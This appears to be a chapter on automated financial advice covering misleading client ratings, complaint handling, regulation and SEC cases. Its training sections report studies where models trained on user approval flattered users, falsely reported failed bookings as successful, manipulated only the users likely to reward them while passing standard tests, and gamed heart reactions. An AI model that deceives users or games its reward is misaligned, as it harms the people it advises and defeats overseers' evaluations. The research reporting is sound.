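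Clients of human advisers have the same difficulty. In 2012 ASIC published a study of 64 people who had found their own advisers and asked for help with retirement. ASIC graded 39 per cent of the advice as poor, 58 per cent as adequate and 3 per cent, or two cases, as good. InvestSMART, an Australian investment site, reports that 86 per cent of the clients rated their advice as good and 5 per cent as poor. So about 25 people received poor advice, but only about three of the 64 rated their advice as poor. Some of the advisers had left out the client's debts, as Ruth's service did.

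Bad advice doesn't become much easier for clients to notice over time. A fund that charges 1 per cent instead of 0.1 costs Ruth an extra $720 a year, which she is unlikely to notice because her half-and-half portfolio typically swings by about $7,200 a year. Too much risk is even harder to notice. If shares beat cash by 5 per cent a year on average, with a volatility of 18 per cent, they come out ahead in about 61 per cent of years, so a client with far too many shares will be glad to have them in most years. The cost of Ruth's card debt appears on her card statement rather than in her investment account, so she has no reason to connect it with the advice.

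### Rising markets and missing clients

People tend to judge a decision by its result, even when they know that chance produced the result. Suppose two clients each have $80,000 and should each hold 30 per cent in shares, but the service puts 80 per cent of one client's money in shares. If shares rise by 20 per cent, the well-advised client gains $4,800 and the badly advised one gains $12,800, so the badly advised client has more reason to give five stars. Comparing two versions of a service over the same weeks doesn't solve this, because the version that takes more risk will still look better while the market rises. A firm can avoid some of the problem by asking for ratings before clients have seen any returns.

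Few clients respond to requests for ratings, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients answer a survey and 90 of them are satisfied. The share of all clients who are satisfied could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if nobody else is, to 99 per cent, if everybody else is. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the survey alone can't show where. Phoning 50 randomly chosen clients who didn't answer would help more than getting responses from another 100 volunteers.

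Firms usually don't survey clients who have left, so the average rating can rise without any improvement in the service. Suppose 1,000 clients would give an average of 4.0 stars, and then the 200 unhappiest, who would each give two stars, close their accounts. The remaining 800 would give an average of 4.5.

Ratings can rise while advice gets worse, even if every client responds. Suppose a firm replaces its service with a friendlier version that has a shorter questionnaire, and one of the dropped questions is about debt.

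| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsuitable recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Average rating from clients with suitable advice | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Average rating from clients with unsuitable advice | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Average rating from all clients | 3.99 | 4.39 |

The manager sees a gain of 0.4 stars. The 50 extra unsuitable recommendations reduced version B's average by only 0.005 stars, because the clients who received them were nearly as pleased as everyone else.

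### An experiment with a known right answer

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people can tell better advice from worse. They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed valid data from 60. Each participant played an invented investor, described in a story of 150 to 200 words that implied three preferences without listing them. One investor was cautious and wanted regular dividends, another liked fast-growing healthcare companies, and a third took risks on undervalued companies.

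An AI adviser first interviewed each participant to find out those preferences. The participant then discussed four companies with it, one at a time, and ranked their shares by how much they wanted to invest in each. A financial expert had already scored each share from 0 to 3 by how many of the investor's three preferences it met. These scores gave the researchers a correct ranking, which they wouldn't have had if the participants had been investing for themselves. This standard is narrower than suitability because it ignores matters such as debt.

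The researchers measured agreement with the expert by Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of shares and d is the difference between a share's positions in the two rankings. With four shares, identical rankings score 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8 and a reversed order gives −1. Random rankings score zero on average.

Twenty-nine participants compared an adviser that had no information about their preferences with a personalised one that received a summary of the interview. The other 31 compared two personalised advisers, one extroverted in manner and the other conscientious. Each participant tried both advisers in random order. In this table, an interview succeeded if it captured more than half of the investor's preferences.

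| Adviser | Agreement with expert, all participants | Interview succeeded | Interview failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | 0.11 | – | – |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalisation appears to help, but the researchers didn't mark the overall rise from 0.11 to 0.31 as statistically significant. The 0.48 after successful interviews was significantly better than both the 0.11 without personalisation and the −0.23 after failed interviews. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the interviews in the personalised group failed, so the −0.23 comes from very few people. Participants who explained their preferences clearly may also have understood shares better, which would account for some of the gap.

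Interviews failed mainly because some participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares, and because the model sometimes recorded preferences that the participant hadn't expressed. On average, the model captured 70 per cent of the preferences, compared with 85 per cent for a human expert who did the same job. For the risk-taking investor, the model captured only 53 per cent, while the expert captured 89 per cent.

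Participants' ratings barely reflected this. They rated each adviser from 1 to 7 on seven statements. For "The advisor understands my needs", the adviser that did not have their preferences averaged 5.76 and the personalised one 5.72. Overall satisfaction was 5.35 for the non-personalised adviser and 5.69 for the personalised one, a difference that could easily be chance. The only significant difference was that participants thought the personalised adviser provided more of the financial knowledge they needed.

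The 5.76 rating shows why firms should be careful how they ask clients whether the service understood them. Participants had just described their preferences in the interview, so they may have assumed that the adviser was using those preferences. A general question therefore measures the client's impression of being understood. Ruth could give a more useful answer if the service showed her the facts it had recorded and asked her to correct any errors.

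The extroverted adviser did clearly better on one measure, participants' willingness to use it, which averaged 5.46 compared with 4.89 for the conscientious adviser. This difference remained significant after a standard correction for asking seven questions. The gap in overall satisfaction, 5.58 against 5.27, was not significant. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, and the researchers read the conversations and found that it tended to overlook serious drawbacks.

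Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people may put more trust in an adviser that gives worse advice. Their results fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because the researchers didn't report the gap in agreement with the expert, 0.12 against 0.26, as significant. A safer conclusion is that a cheerful manner made people more eager to use an adviser that showed no sign of being better.

All the advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the study is evidence about how people judge advice, not about how good current systems are. A stronger model would probably misread fewer clients, but the clients it did misread would be no better at noticing the mistake.

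Clients may like an adviser whose advice has no effect on them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants found AI advisers less annoying than human ones and less prone to exaggerate. But neither AI nor human advisers changed what participants did when their choices carried a reward. Participants were also about as confident in their decisions with AI advice, human advice or none.

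### How training uses ratings

A misleading rating does more damage when a developer trains a model to earn it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score, called the reward, usually combines several signals. A simple version for an advice service would be

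reward = suitability + w × approval

Here w is the weight on clients' approval. Few users rate any given reply, so developers often train a second model to predict how users would react.

Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot which fund to buy. One reply tells her to pay off her credit card first, and scores 0.9 for suitability and 0.4 for predicted approval. Another congratulates her on starting to invest and names a fund, and scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total score is suitability plus w times predicted approval. If w is 0.5, the first reply scores higher, at 1.10 to 1.05. If w is 0.7, the second does, at 1.23 to 1.18. Training favours the flattering reply whenever w is above 0.6, even though nobody has decided that flattering Ruth is better than helping her.

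Stronger training makes the effect larger. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mathematically for sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a false belief that the user's prompt reveals. One way to represent the strength of training is N, the number of replies from which the system picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's replies are sycophantic and these always score higher than the honest ones. The chance that the system picks a sycophantic reply is then 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 20 per cent for one reply, 59 per cent for four and 97 per cent for 16.

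### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company said these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so they are one likely cause among several.

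User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. If a developer trains a model on one kind of feedback and then uses the same kind to decide whether to release it, that feedback can't catch the mistakes it caused in training.

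OpenAI said it would block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user tests looked good and the only evidence was experts' judgement. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That weighting should help with flattery that users tire of after a week, but much less with financial advice, since Ruth could stay satisfied for years with a fund she should not have bought.

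### What researchers found before and after

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned about this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when told of the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

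The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the first model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder to detect. In another task, adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data.

The most important result for advice firms comes from an experiment with simulated users who described personal problems. Only 2 per cent of them would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to identify these users from hints in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model before and after training. A similar model in an advice service might give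 most clients sound advice and flatter the few who seem likely to reward it, and neither the average rating nor a small random sample would reveal this. Because the study used simulated users and small models, it shows that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

Later work used feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's AI chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to only about 0.1 per cent of messages. They fixed the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on predicted hearts.

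| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The model said "bye" more often because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A chatbot can skip questions and still be pleasant to talk to, but a financial adviser that skipped them would miss debts like Ruth's.

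Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictions of the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts users gave. So a firm can predict approval very well and still train the wrong behaviour.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta researchers, reports similar problems with AI characters that people chat to for entertainment. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so models trained to predict thumbs-ups scored long answers above clarifying questions. Users also gave thumbs-ups at the end of chats, where flattery was common.

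In the twelfth version of Meta's system, a model that scored replies rated the new version higher than the old one in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but real users engaged with it less. The team afterwards treated any figure above 65 per cent as a sign that training had gone too far. It also judged predicted user reactions unsafe to use as a direct reward, and used them only as additional scores when choosing training examples. It did this even though the company's goal was engagement, which users' reactions should measure fairly well.

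A newer approach is to predict several kinds of behaviour instead of one reaction. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts what users will do over several time periods, and lets developers reward some behaviours and penalise others. This can show how a model is gaming its reward. For example, if hearts rise while later visits fall, something is probably wrong. These predictions would not reveal an unsuitable portfolio unless one of the predicted behaviours depended on suitability.

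### Using ratings without being misled

The simplest safeguard is to ask clients only what they can answer, and to keep those answers separate from judgements about the advice.

| Question | Who answers | What the firm does with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was anything hard to follow? | Client | Rewrites the explanation |
| Which of these facts about you are wrong? | Client | Corrects the profile and checks the advice |
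| Is there anything important about your money that we didn't ask? | Client | Sends the case to a reviewer |
| Does the recommendation suit this client? | Qualified reviewer | Measures the quality of the advice |

Ruth can mention her card when she answers the third question. The firm shouldn't average these answers into one score, because the chatbot's politeness would then offset a wrong fact.

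Ratings can also help a firm choose cases for expert review. A low rating might come from a client who sensed that something was missing, or from one who disliked sound advice. The reviewer should judge the file before seeing the rating, because an angry comment may influence the verdict. The firm also needs to review some five-star cases, since most of the mistakes made by a service that clients find pleasant may be in those cases. For example, a five-star rating from a client who has just put all her savings into one risky fund deserves a closer look than a three-star rating from a client who found the form too long.

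To compare versions of the service, the firm needs a set of cases that experts have scored and that are never used for training. If the developers train on those cases, the model can learn the right answers for those clients without improving for anyone else. The same can happen more slowly if the firm keeps choosing whichever version does best on the same cases, so it should replace some of them regularly.

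Suppose experts compare old and new advice for 400 such clients. In 14 cases the old advice was suitable and the new advice is not, and in six the reverse is true. Unsuitable advice has therefore risen by eight cases, or two percentage points, but the true change could plausibly be anything from a small fall to a rise of about four points. A manager who wants proof of harm before stopping a release would go ahead, while a more careful manager would ask for evidence that any rise is less than, say, half a point, and would hold the new version back until experts had scored more cases. If each review costs $30, checking the new advice for all 400 clients costs $12,000, which is small for a service with 100,000 clients.

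The test cases should vary how clients speak as well as their finances. Given Williams and colleagues' results, one test could change only how trusting Ruth sounds, perhaps by adding "I always do what you tell me". The recommendation should stay the same. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tests financial models in a related way, by having the user contradict a correct answer or insist on a wrong one. A firm could have Ruth reply that she would rather invest than pay off her card, and check whether the chatbot still explains what the debt costs her.

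The most important safeguard is a rule that higher satisfaction can't offset worse suitability. The firm first rejects any version that gives more unsuitable advice than the current one, and compares ratings only among the versions that remain. Version B in the earlier example would be rejected however much its star rating rose. The same rule can apply in training. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. In Ruth's case, the reply that names a fund would be ruled out before anyone considered how much she would like it.

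One objection is that satisfaction can itself benefit clients. Suppose version A gives suitable advice to 950 of 1,000 clients but is so dull that only 500 follow it, while a friendlier version gives suitable advice to 945 and 700 follow it. The strict rule rejects the friendlier version, although it might help more people. But some of the extra followers would be acting on unsuitable advice, and star ratings can't show whether the gains outweigh the losses. The firm could also keep the friendlier wording and fix the advice, which for version B would mean restoring the question about debt.

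## Turning complaints and corrections into repairs

A star rating rarely shows what went wrong, but a specific report gives staff something to check. Suppose Ruth's provider now includes pensions in its advice, and she writes in its chat: "You say I have $300,000 in my pension. I have $150,000. I think you've counted it twice." If she is right, the provider's advice assumes she is far better prepared for retirement than she is, and the same error may affect other clients.

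### What kind of report it is

Different reports need different responses.

| What the client writes | Likely type of report | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| "I earn $62,000, not $26,000" | Wrong fact about one client | Corrects it and reruns that client's advice |
| "I want to take less risk now" | Changed preference | Confirms it and updates that client's profile |
| "You've counted my pension twice" | System defect | Repairs the software and looks for other clients affected |
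| "I've lost 9 per cent since June" | Disappointment with returns | Checks whether the advice was sound when given, and explains |

If the firm treats Ruth's report as an error in her data alone, someone deletes the extra pension and she is satisfied, but the software keeps doubling other people's pensions. The firm may also mistake clients' disappointment for a software defect, cut everyone's shareholdings after a bad quarter, and spoil sound portfolios.

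The initial label on a complaint or correction can also be wrong. If 40 clients swap digits when entering their salary, the form is probably at fault. A client who lost 9 per cent in a portfolio that should have fallen by 5 per cent may have found a defect.

The firm's legal duties don't depend on the label either. ASIC (2020) defines a complaint in its guide RG 271 as an expression of dissatisfaction to which the client explicitly or implicitly expects a response. Ruth doesn't have to use the word "complaint" or complain in writing, and the firm can't call her message "feedback" just because it thinks she is wrong. Survey comments generally don't count, because the client doesn't expect a reply. If Ruth had typed the same sentence into a survey, the firm would have no deadline for answering her, but it would learn just as much about the fault.

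### Following the pension report

Suppose that on 1 May the firm released version 4.2 of its software, which lets clients link their pension accounts. Ruth sends her message on 7 September. This table shows who might make each decision and what the firm should record.

| Step | Who decides | What the firm records |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Complaints handler | Ruth's exact words, the time and what she wants |
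| Urgent protection | Duty officer | Which trades the officer stopped, and when |
| Link to the advice | Engineer | Her answers, the imported data, the recommendation and the software version |
| Root-cause analysis | Head of advice | Each cause and the evidence for it |
| Search for others | Head of compliance | The search terms, the clients found and the reasons for excluding any |
| Repair | Head of advice | The old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change |
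| Test | Tester who didn't write the repair | The cases, results and any failures |
| Sign-off | Senior manager with no sales target | The manager's name, decision and remaining concerns |
| Release | Operations manager | The new version number, the time and which clients it covers |
| Remediation | Head of compliance | Each client's loss, how staff calculated it and the payment |
| Reply | Complaints manager | The letter and the reasons in it |

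The handler acknowledges the message within one business day, as ASIC expects, and the duty officer stops a $4,000 share purchase due the next morning. The officer doesn't sell anything yet, because some people do have two pensions of similar size and Ruth could be mistaken.

The engineer then finds the logged advice. Ruth typed "school pension, $150,000" into the questionnaire in March. In May she linked an account called Education Employees' Fund, with the same balance, and version 4.2 added the two together. This raised her score for ability to bear a loss, so the service put 60 per cent of her $80,000 in shares instead of 40 per cent. The version number matters because an engineer who tested a later version might find nothing wrong and close the case.

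Root-cause analysis means tracing a problem to the data, rule, model or process that produced it. The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024), a review of 40 British firms, describes one that used the "Five Whys", asking why of each answer in turn. For Ruth, the answers might be:

1. Her total was wrong because the software counted one pension as two.
2. It did so because it compared only the names of the funds, which differed.
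3. It compared only names because the designers expected clients to choose their fund from a list.
4. Testing missed the fault because each test client either typed in a pension or linked one, and none did both.
5. Nobody added such a client because the firm didn't require new test cases when a feature affected an old question.

If the firm fixes only the comparison of names, it could make the same mistake when it lets clients link their savings accounts. A repair based on the fifth answer would prevent this. Many firms stop investigating too early. The FCA describes one firm that traced a rise in complaints to human error and gave its staff support, but didn't consider whether to improve its controls or compensate customers.

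### Stopping the advice and telling the regulator

Once the engineer can reproduce the fault, the firm should follow RG 255 and suspend the affected advice until it has made the repair. If the firm can show that the fault affects only clients who have both typed in and linked a pension, it could probably stop advice for those clients alone. Otherwise, it should stop all advice.

ASIC adds that suspension alone is unlikely to be enough. It expects firms to review advice that may have been defective, contact clients who received inappropriate advice and compensate those who lost money. The firm may also have to notify ASIC of a "reportable situation", which includes significant breaches of its legal duties. It must do this in writing within 30 calendar days of first knowing that there are reasonable grounds to believe one has arisen. That period can begin before the investigation ends, so the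 head of compliance should record the date the firm first knew it had those grounds.

### Repairing the fault without causing another

The head of compliance searches for clients who have typed in one pension and linked another since 1 May, and finds 2,600. Their balances and their answers to a short question show that 2,000 had one pension counted twice, while the other 600 have two pensions.

When a client links an account, the system should ask whether the typed pension and the linked one are the same, and hold the advice until the client answers. Deleting the typed pension automatically would correct Ruth's plan but remove a real pension from the plans of 600 other people. Before anyone signs off the repair, the tester should try it on clients whose pension was entered twice and on clients with two separate pensions.

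The firm can release the repair to a small group first, and a month later check the advice given to 100 clients with linked pensions. This check is easy to forget. The FCA found that many firms had made changes but didn't say whether they had checked that the changes worked.

### Putting clients right

Remediation should put clients in the position they would have been in with correct advice. Suppose shares have fallen by 15 per cent since Ruth followed the recommendation, and bonds haven't moved. She held $16,000 too much in shares, so she lost an extra 0.15 × $16,000 = $2,400. The firm should pay her that and offer to correct her portfolio.

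The doubled pension changed the portfolios of 1,200 of the 2,000 clients. Suppose 900 of them lost an average of $2,000 and 300 gained an average of $1,000 because they invested at a luckier time. The firm owes $1.8 million, and it shouldn't subtract the $300,000 of gains, because one client's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. The remaining 800 clients have the right portfolio but an inflated forecast of their retirement income. The firm needs to tell them, since some may have saved less because of the forecast.

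Insurance may not cover all of the clients' losses. ASIC warns that an insurer may treat many clients' losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. If those losses total $1.8 million and the firm's policy pays at most $1 million per claim, the firm has to pay the remaining $800,000 itself.

The firm should reply to Ruth without waiting until it has compensated everyone else. The reply should tell her that she was right, what the mistake did to her portfolio, how the firm calculated the $2,400, and how to take the matter further if she disagrees.

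### Complaint rules in three countries

The rules that would apply to Ruth's report depend on where she lives. The Australian duties below come from RG 271. The British ones come from the FCA's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules*, the time limits in DISP 1.6, and the Consumer Duty, a set of standards for how firms treat retail customers. The American ones come from FINRA's Rules 3110, 4513 and 4530, which apply to brokers.

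| | Australia | UK | US brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a client can complain | In speech or writing | By any reasonable means | In writing, including electronically |
| Final reply | 30 calendar days for most complaints | Eight weeks | No fixed deadline |
| Recurring problems | Firm must analyse complaints to find them | Firm must look for root causes and correct them where reasonable | Firm must keep complaint records for four years and report statistics every quarter |
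| Clients who haven't complained | ASIC expects the firm to identify and compensate those affected | Firm must act on foreseeable harm it has caused, whatever the source of the information | Not covered by the complaint rules |

The eight-week limit is long-standing, but Forvis Mazars' *Shaping the future of consumer redress* reports that since 1 June 2026 British firms have had to mention it when they acknowledge a complaint.

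The last row matters most for a software fault. In Britain, the FCA's *PRIN 2A.10 Redress or other appropriate action* covers harm that nobody has complained about. A firm must investigate, assess what redress is appropriate and offer it. It must also explain its decision to customers and tell them they can complain if they disagree. MiFID investment firms, which follow rules that originated in the EU, have a shorter list of steps. In Australia, a firm's board must make clear who is responsible for managing problems that complaints reveal.

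British firms may also have to report problems to the regulator. Finance Connect reports that guidance in force since June 2026 gives several criteria for doing so, including possible redress of more than £10 million or more than half the firm's yearly revenue from the product. A small robo-adviser could reach the revenue threshold long before the £10 million one.

FINRA's Rule 4530 also requires brokers to report some of their own violations within 30 days, including those that affect many customers. FINRA's complaint rules, like its guidance on AI, don't cover advisers registered with the SEC. SEC rules require those advisers to keep written communications about their recommendations, including messages like Ruth's, but these rules don't set a deadline for answering them.

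### Why silence proves little

Suppose 5 per cent of the clients affected by a defect notice it, and 20 per cent of those complain. The expected number of complaints is

clients affected × share who notice × share of those who complain

For the pension defect, this gives 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 20 complaints, or about one a week over the 18 weeks before Ruth wrote. Staff might file them under "forecast", "account linking" and "too much risk" without seeing a connection. Recording the software version and the part of the client's data involved in each complaint would make the pattern easier to see.

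If each client affected by a defect independently has a 1 per cent chance of complaining, a defect that affects 50 clients has about a 61 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of producing no complaints. Even a defect that affects 300 clients has about a 5 per cent chance of producing none. A firm that waits for several similar complaints before it investigates will therefore miss most small defects, so one credible report should be enough to start an investigation.

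Those percentages are invented, and the real ones vary between faults. A client would probably notice a missing $5,000 deposit within days. A doubled pension is much harder to notice, because few people question a forecast in which they can retire comfortably. When a firm finds a defect by some means other than complaints, it can estimate what share of affected clients complain. If 2,000 clients were affected and 12 had already complained, the rate for that kind of defect was 0.6 per cent.

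Clients' behaviour can reveal problems that complaints miss. If clients who linked a pension withdraw their money at a rate of 1.5 per cent a month, compared with 1 per cent for other clients, staff should read some of the files, although people who link accounts may just be more willing to switch providers. Reversed decisions, such as accepting a new portfolio and undoing the change within a week, are also informative. People who never complained may have made useful remarks in calls or chats. The FCA suggests that smaller firms listen to a sample of calls and ask staff about customers who seemed confused.

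None of this finds clients who haven't noticed anything, so the firm has to contact some of them. Suppose it has 100,000 clients and staff phone 150 at random to go through the facts on their profiles. If 2,000 clients have a doubled pension, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them is in the sample. Staff would need to make about 6,000 calls to have the same chance of finding a defect that affects 50 clients. A database search is better for rare defects. Here, staff could list every client who has two pensions with nearly equal balances.

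### Wealthfront's missing check

Two American cases, both about tax-loss harvesting, show how long a fault can last without such checks. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. In tax-loss harvesting, software sells an investment that has fallen in value so that the client can use the loss to reduce a tax bill, and usually buys something similar. If the client buys the same or a substantially identical investment within 30 days, the transaction is a wash sale, and American tax law disallows the loss for that year.

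The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that from October 2012 until mid-May 2016, Wealthfront told clients it monitored all their accounts to avoid any trade that might cause a wash sale, but its software did no such monitoring. Wash sales could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or a client ordered a trade. They occurred in at least 31 per cent of enrolled accounts, but made up only about 2.3 per cent of the tax losses harvested from 2014 to 2016. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty in one of the SEC's first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers.

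Wealthfront had no written procedure for checking that its description of the service matched what the software did. A simple procedure would have been to find, for each factual claim in the document, a test that could prove it false. For wash sales, staff could have searched the trading records for investments that a client sold at a loss and bought again within 30 days. By the end, 31 per cent of accounts were affected, so checking the full history of ten random accounts would have had about a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one wash sale.

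### Betterment's four failures

The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes four separate problems with another robo-adviser's tax-loss harvesting.

| What failed | How long it lasted | Accounts or clients affected | Lost tax benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checked accounts every other trading day, while some marketing still said daily | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million |
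| Betterment didn't disclose limits on harvesting for clients who combined its portfolio with another manager's | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million |
| Two databases failed to connect, which turned harvesting off | April 2016 to January 2019 | At least 150 | $1.1 million, together with the next row |
| A coding error turned harvesting off for joint trust accounts | November 2015 to June 2018 | Over 600 | |

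The less frequent checks cost each affected client an average of $76 over about three years, a loss almost nobody would notice. The two coding errors cost about $1,570 per harmed account, but a client could have detected that loss only by working out which trades the software should have made. Betterment learned of the database error after an outside adviser asked about it, and of the trust-account error after a client did. Each error had lasted more than two and a half years.

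A nightly check could have caught both coding errors within a day by reporting any accounts whose owners had turned harvesting on but that the software had not checked. This requires an accurate record of who had turned harvesting on, which Betterment did not have until October 2017.

Betterment moved away from daily checks deliberately, so that change needed a different control. Before the release, compliance staff should have searched the website, emails and client documents for statements that the change would make false. Betterment adopted a policy in July 2017 that required a similar review, but some false statements remained for almost two more years. The SEC found that until April 2021 the firm lacked adequate procedures to ensure its engineers and compliance staff communicated.

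Betterment also repaired the faults without properly informing or compensating the affected clients. It knew the database error had lasted nearly three years, but told clients only that they might have missed opportunities in 2018 because of it, and paid some of them a total of about $28,600 for that year alone. It fixed the trust-account error without telling any other affected client, because it had wrongly concluded that nobody was harmed. When the outside adviser asked about the low level of harvesting in accounts that combined portfolios, Betterment credited that adviser's clients with about $9,000 and gave the other affected clients nothing. Under the SEC's order, it paid a $9 million penalty into a fund for the clients it had harmed.

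### Why reports should not change the software automatically

A firm might want its software to learn directly from corrections, since one report can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people. This is often reasonable for facts about a single client. If Ruth corrects her date of birth, the service can confirm it and rerun her advice. But changing a rule also affects clients who never reported anything, so the firm should treat a report only as a proposal to change the rule.

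Some reports are honest mistakes. A client who has forgotten a pension from an old job may insist that the service has counted his pension twice. If the software learned from him to merge pensions that look alike, it would damage the plans of the 600 clients who do have two.

Other reports are coordinated. Suppose 200 members of an investing forum report that the limit on shares for people with small reserves is a bug, because they want to take more risk. Software that counted reports as votes might remove the limit for Ruth as well. Identical wording and a burst of reports on one day are warning signs, but a forum can also spread news of a real defect, so staff have to check the claim itself.

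Clients also differ in how readily they complain. Suppose one fault affects 400 confident investors. If 10 per cent notice it and 40 per cent of those complain, the firm receives 16 complaints. Suppose another affects 2,000 less confident clients. If 5 per cent notice it and 5 per cent of those complain, the firm receives five. If every affected client loses the same amount, the second fault does five times as much harm, but a firm that ranks faults by complaints will fix the other one first. It should rank them by the estimated number of clients affected and the loss to each.

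Commercial pressure can also influence which feedback a firm acts on. If clients complain that the question about debt is intrusive, and removing it would bring in 8 per cent more customers, the sales team has a reason to act on those complaints. The clients who then get bad advice probably won't know enough to object. Praise, too, can be poor evidence that a firm's advice is good. The SEC found that Wealthfront republished positive tweets by its employees, by its investors and by clients who could earn free services by referring others, without disclosing their financial interest.

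Anyone proposing a rule change should state who would gain, who might lose and how the firm checked this. The proposal to delete every typed pension would list 2,000 clients helped and 600 harmed, and a reviewer would probably reject it.

An automatic pause is easier to justify than an automatic change. If 30 clients report the same wrong balance within an hour, the software can stop the affected advice and call the duty officer. Even automatic pauses need a limit, or a small group could shut down the service at will.

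### Using clients' conversations

Complaints often include personal information beyond the problem being reported. While explaining her pension, Ruth might mention that she is worried about her job and that her sister is ill. She can reasonably expect staff to read this while they deal with her report, but she has no good reason to expect the firm to train a chatbot on it or use it to sell her insurance.

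The firm should ask separately for permission to use conversations for training or marketing, and leave both options off unless the client turns them on. A client's refusal should not affect her advice or how the firm handles her complaint. Even if Ruth gives permission, the firm should remove what she wrote about her sister, who hasn't given hers.

Investigators usually need much less than the whole conversation. The engineer needs Ruth's pension entries and the software version, but not her worries about work. For later testing, the firm can create a fictional client with the same two pension entries. This protects Ruth better than removing her name from the real file, where her age, job, town and exact debts might still identify her.

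Consent is also difficult to withdraw once a firm has used a conversation to train a model. Staff can delete the conversation from a database, but they can't easily remove its influence from the model. The firm should tell clients this before they agree, and record which conversations it used to train each version. It may still need to keep the complaint file as a record of the advice and the repair, but that doesn't require a second copy in a training set.

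Privacy also affects how the firm replies. Under RG 271, a post on the firm's own social media page can count as a complaint if the firm can identify and contact the author. ASIC requires the firm to protect the client's privacy when it responds. If Ruth had posted about her pension there, staff should acknowledge the post publicly and discuss her balances privately. The letters to the other 1,999 clients should describe the defect without mentioning her.

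## Who answers for automated advice

When Ruth's provider repaired its pension error, a named person took each decision. But being "responsible" for advice can mean four things, which rarely all apply to one person. It can mean being legally liable to compensate the client, being the named manager who answers to the board or the regulator, having the records and knowledge to show why the software recommended what it did, or having the power to stop the advice or repair the software.

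### One bad recommendation

Suppose Ruth's provider now rents a language model from another company. Ruth mentions her $9,000 card debt in the chat, but the provider's own software leaves it out of the summary it sends to the model. The model recommends putting half her $80,000 in shares and half in bonds. Dan, a reviewer who must review 50 files an hour, sees the same summary and approves the recommendation after 72 seconds. Ruth clicks "accept". Over the next year she pays $1,890 in card interest, while the $9,000 that could have cleared the card earns $450 in her portfolio, so the advice costs her $1,440.

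| | Must compensate Ruth | Answers to the board or regulator | Can explain the fault | Can change things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it kept the chat and the summary | Yes |
| Head of advice | Usually not personally | Yes, for the whole service | With the engineers' help | Only if the engineers must follow the head's instructions |
| Dan | Usually not personally | To his manager, for his own checks | No, because he never saw the chat | Can reject this recommendation |
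| Model supplier | Usually not directly | Not for the advice | Partly, but it never received the debt | Can change the model |
| Ruth | Bears any loss she can't recover | No | Knows about the card but not the summary | Can refuse the advice |

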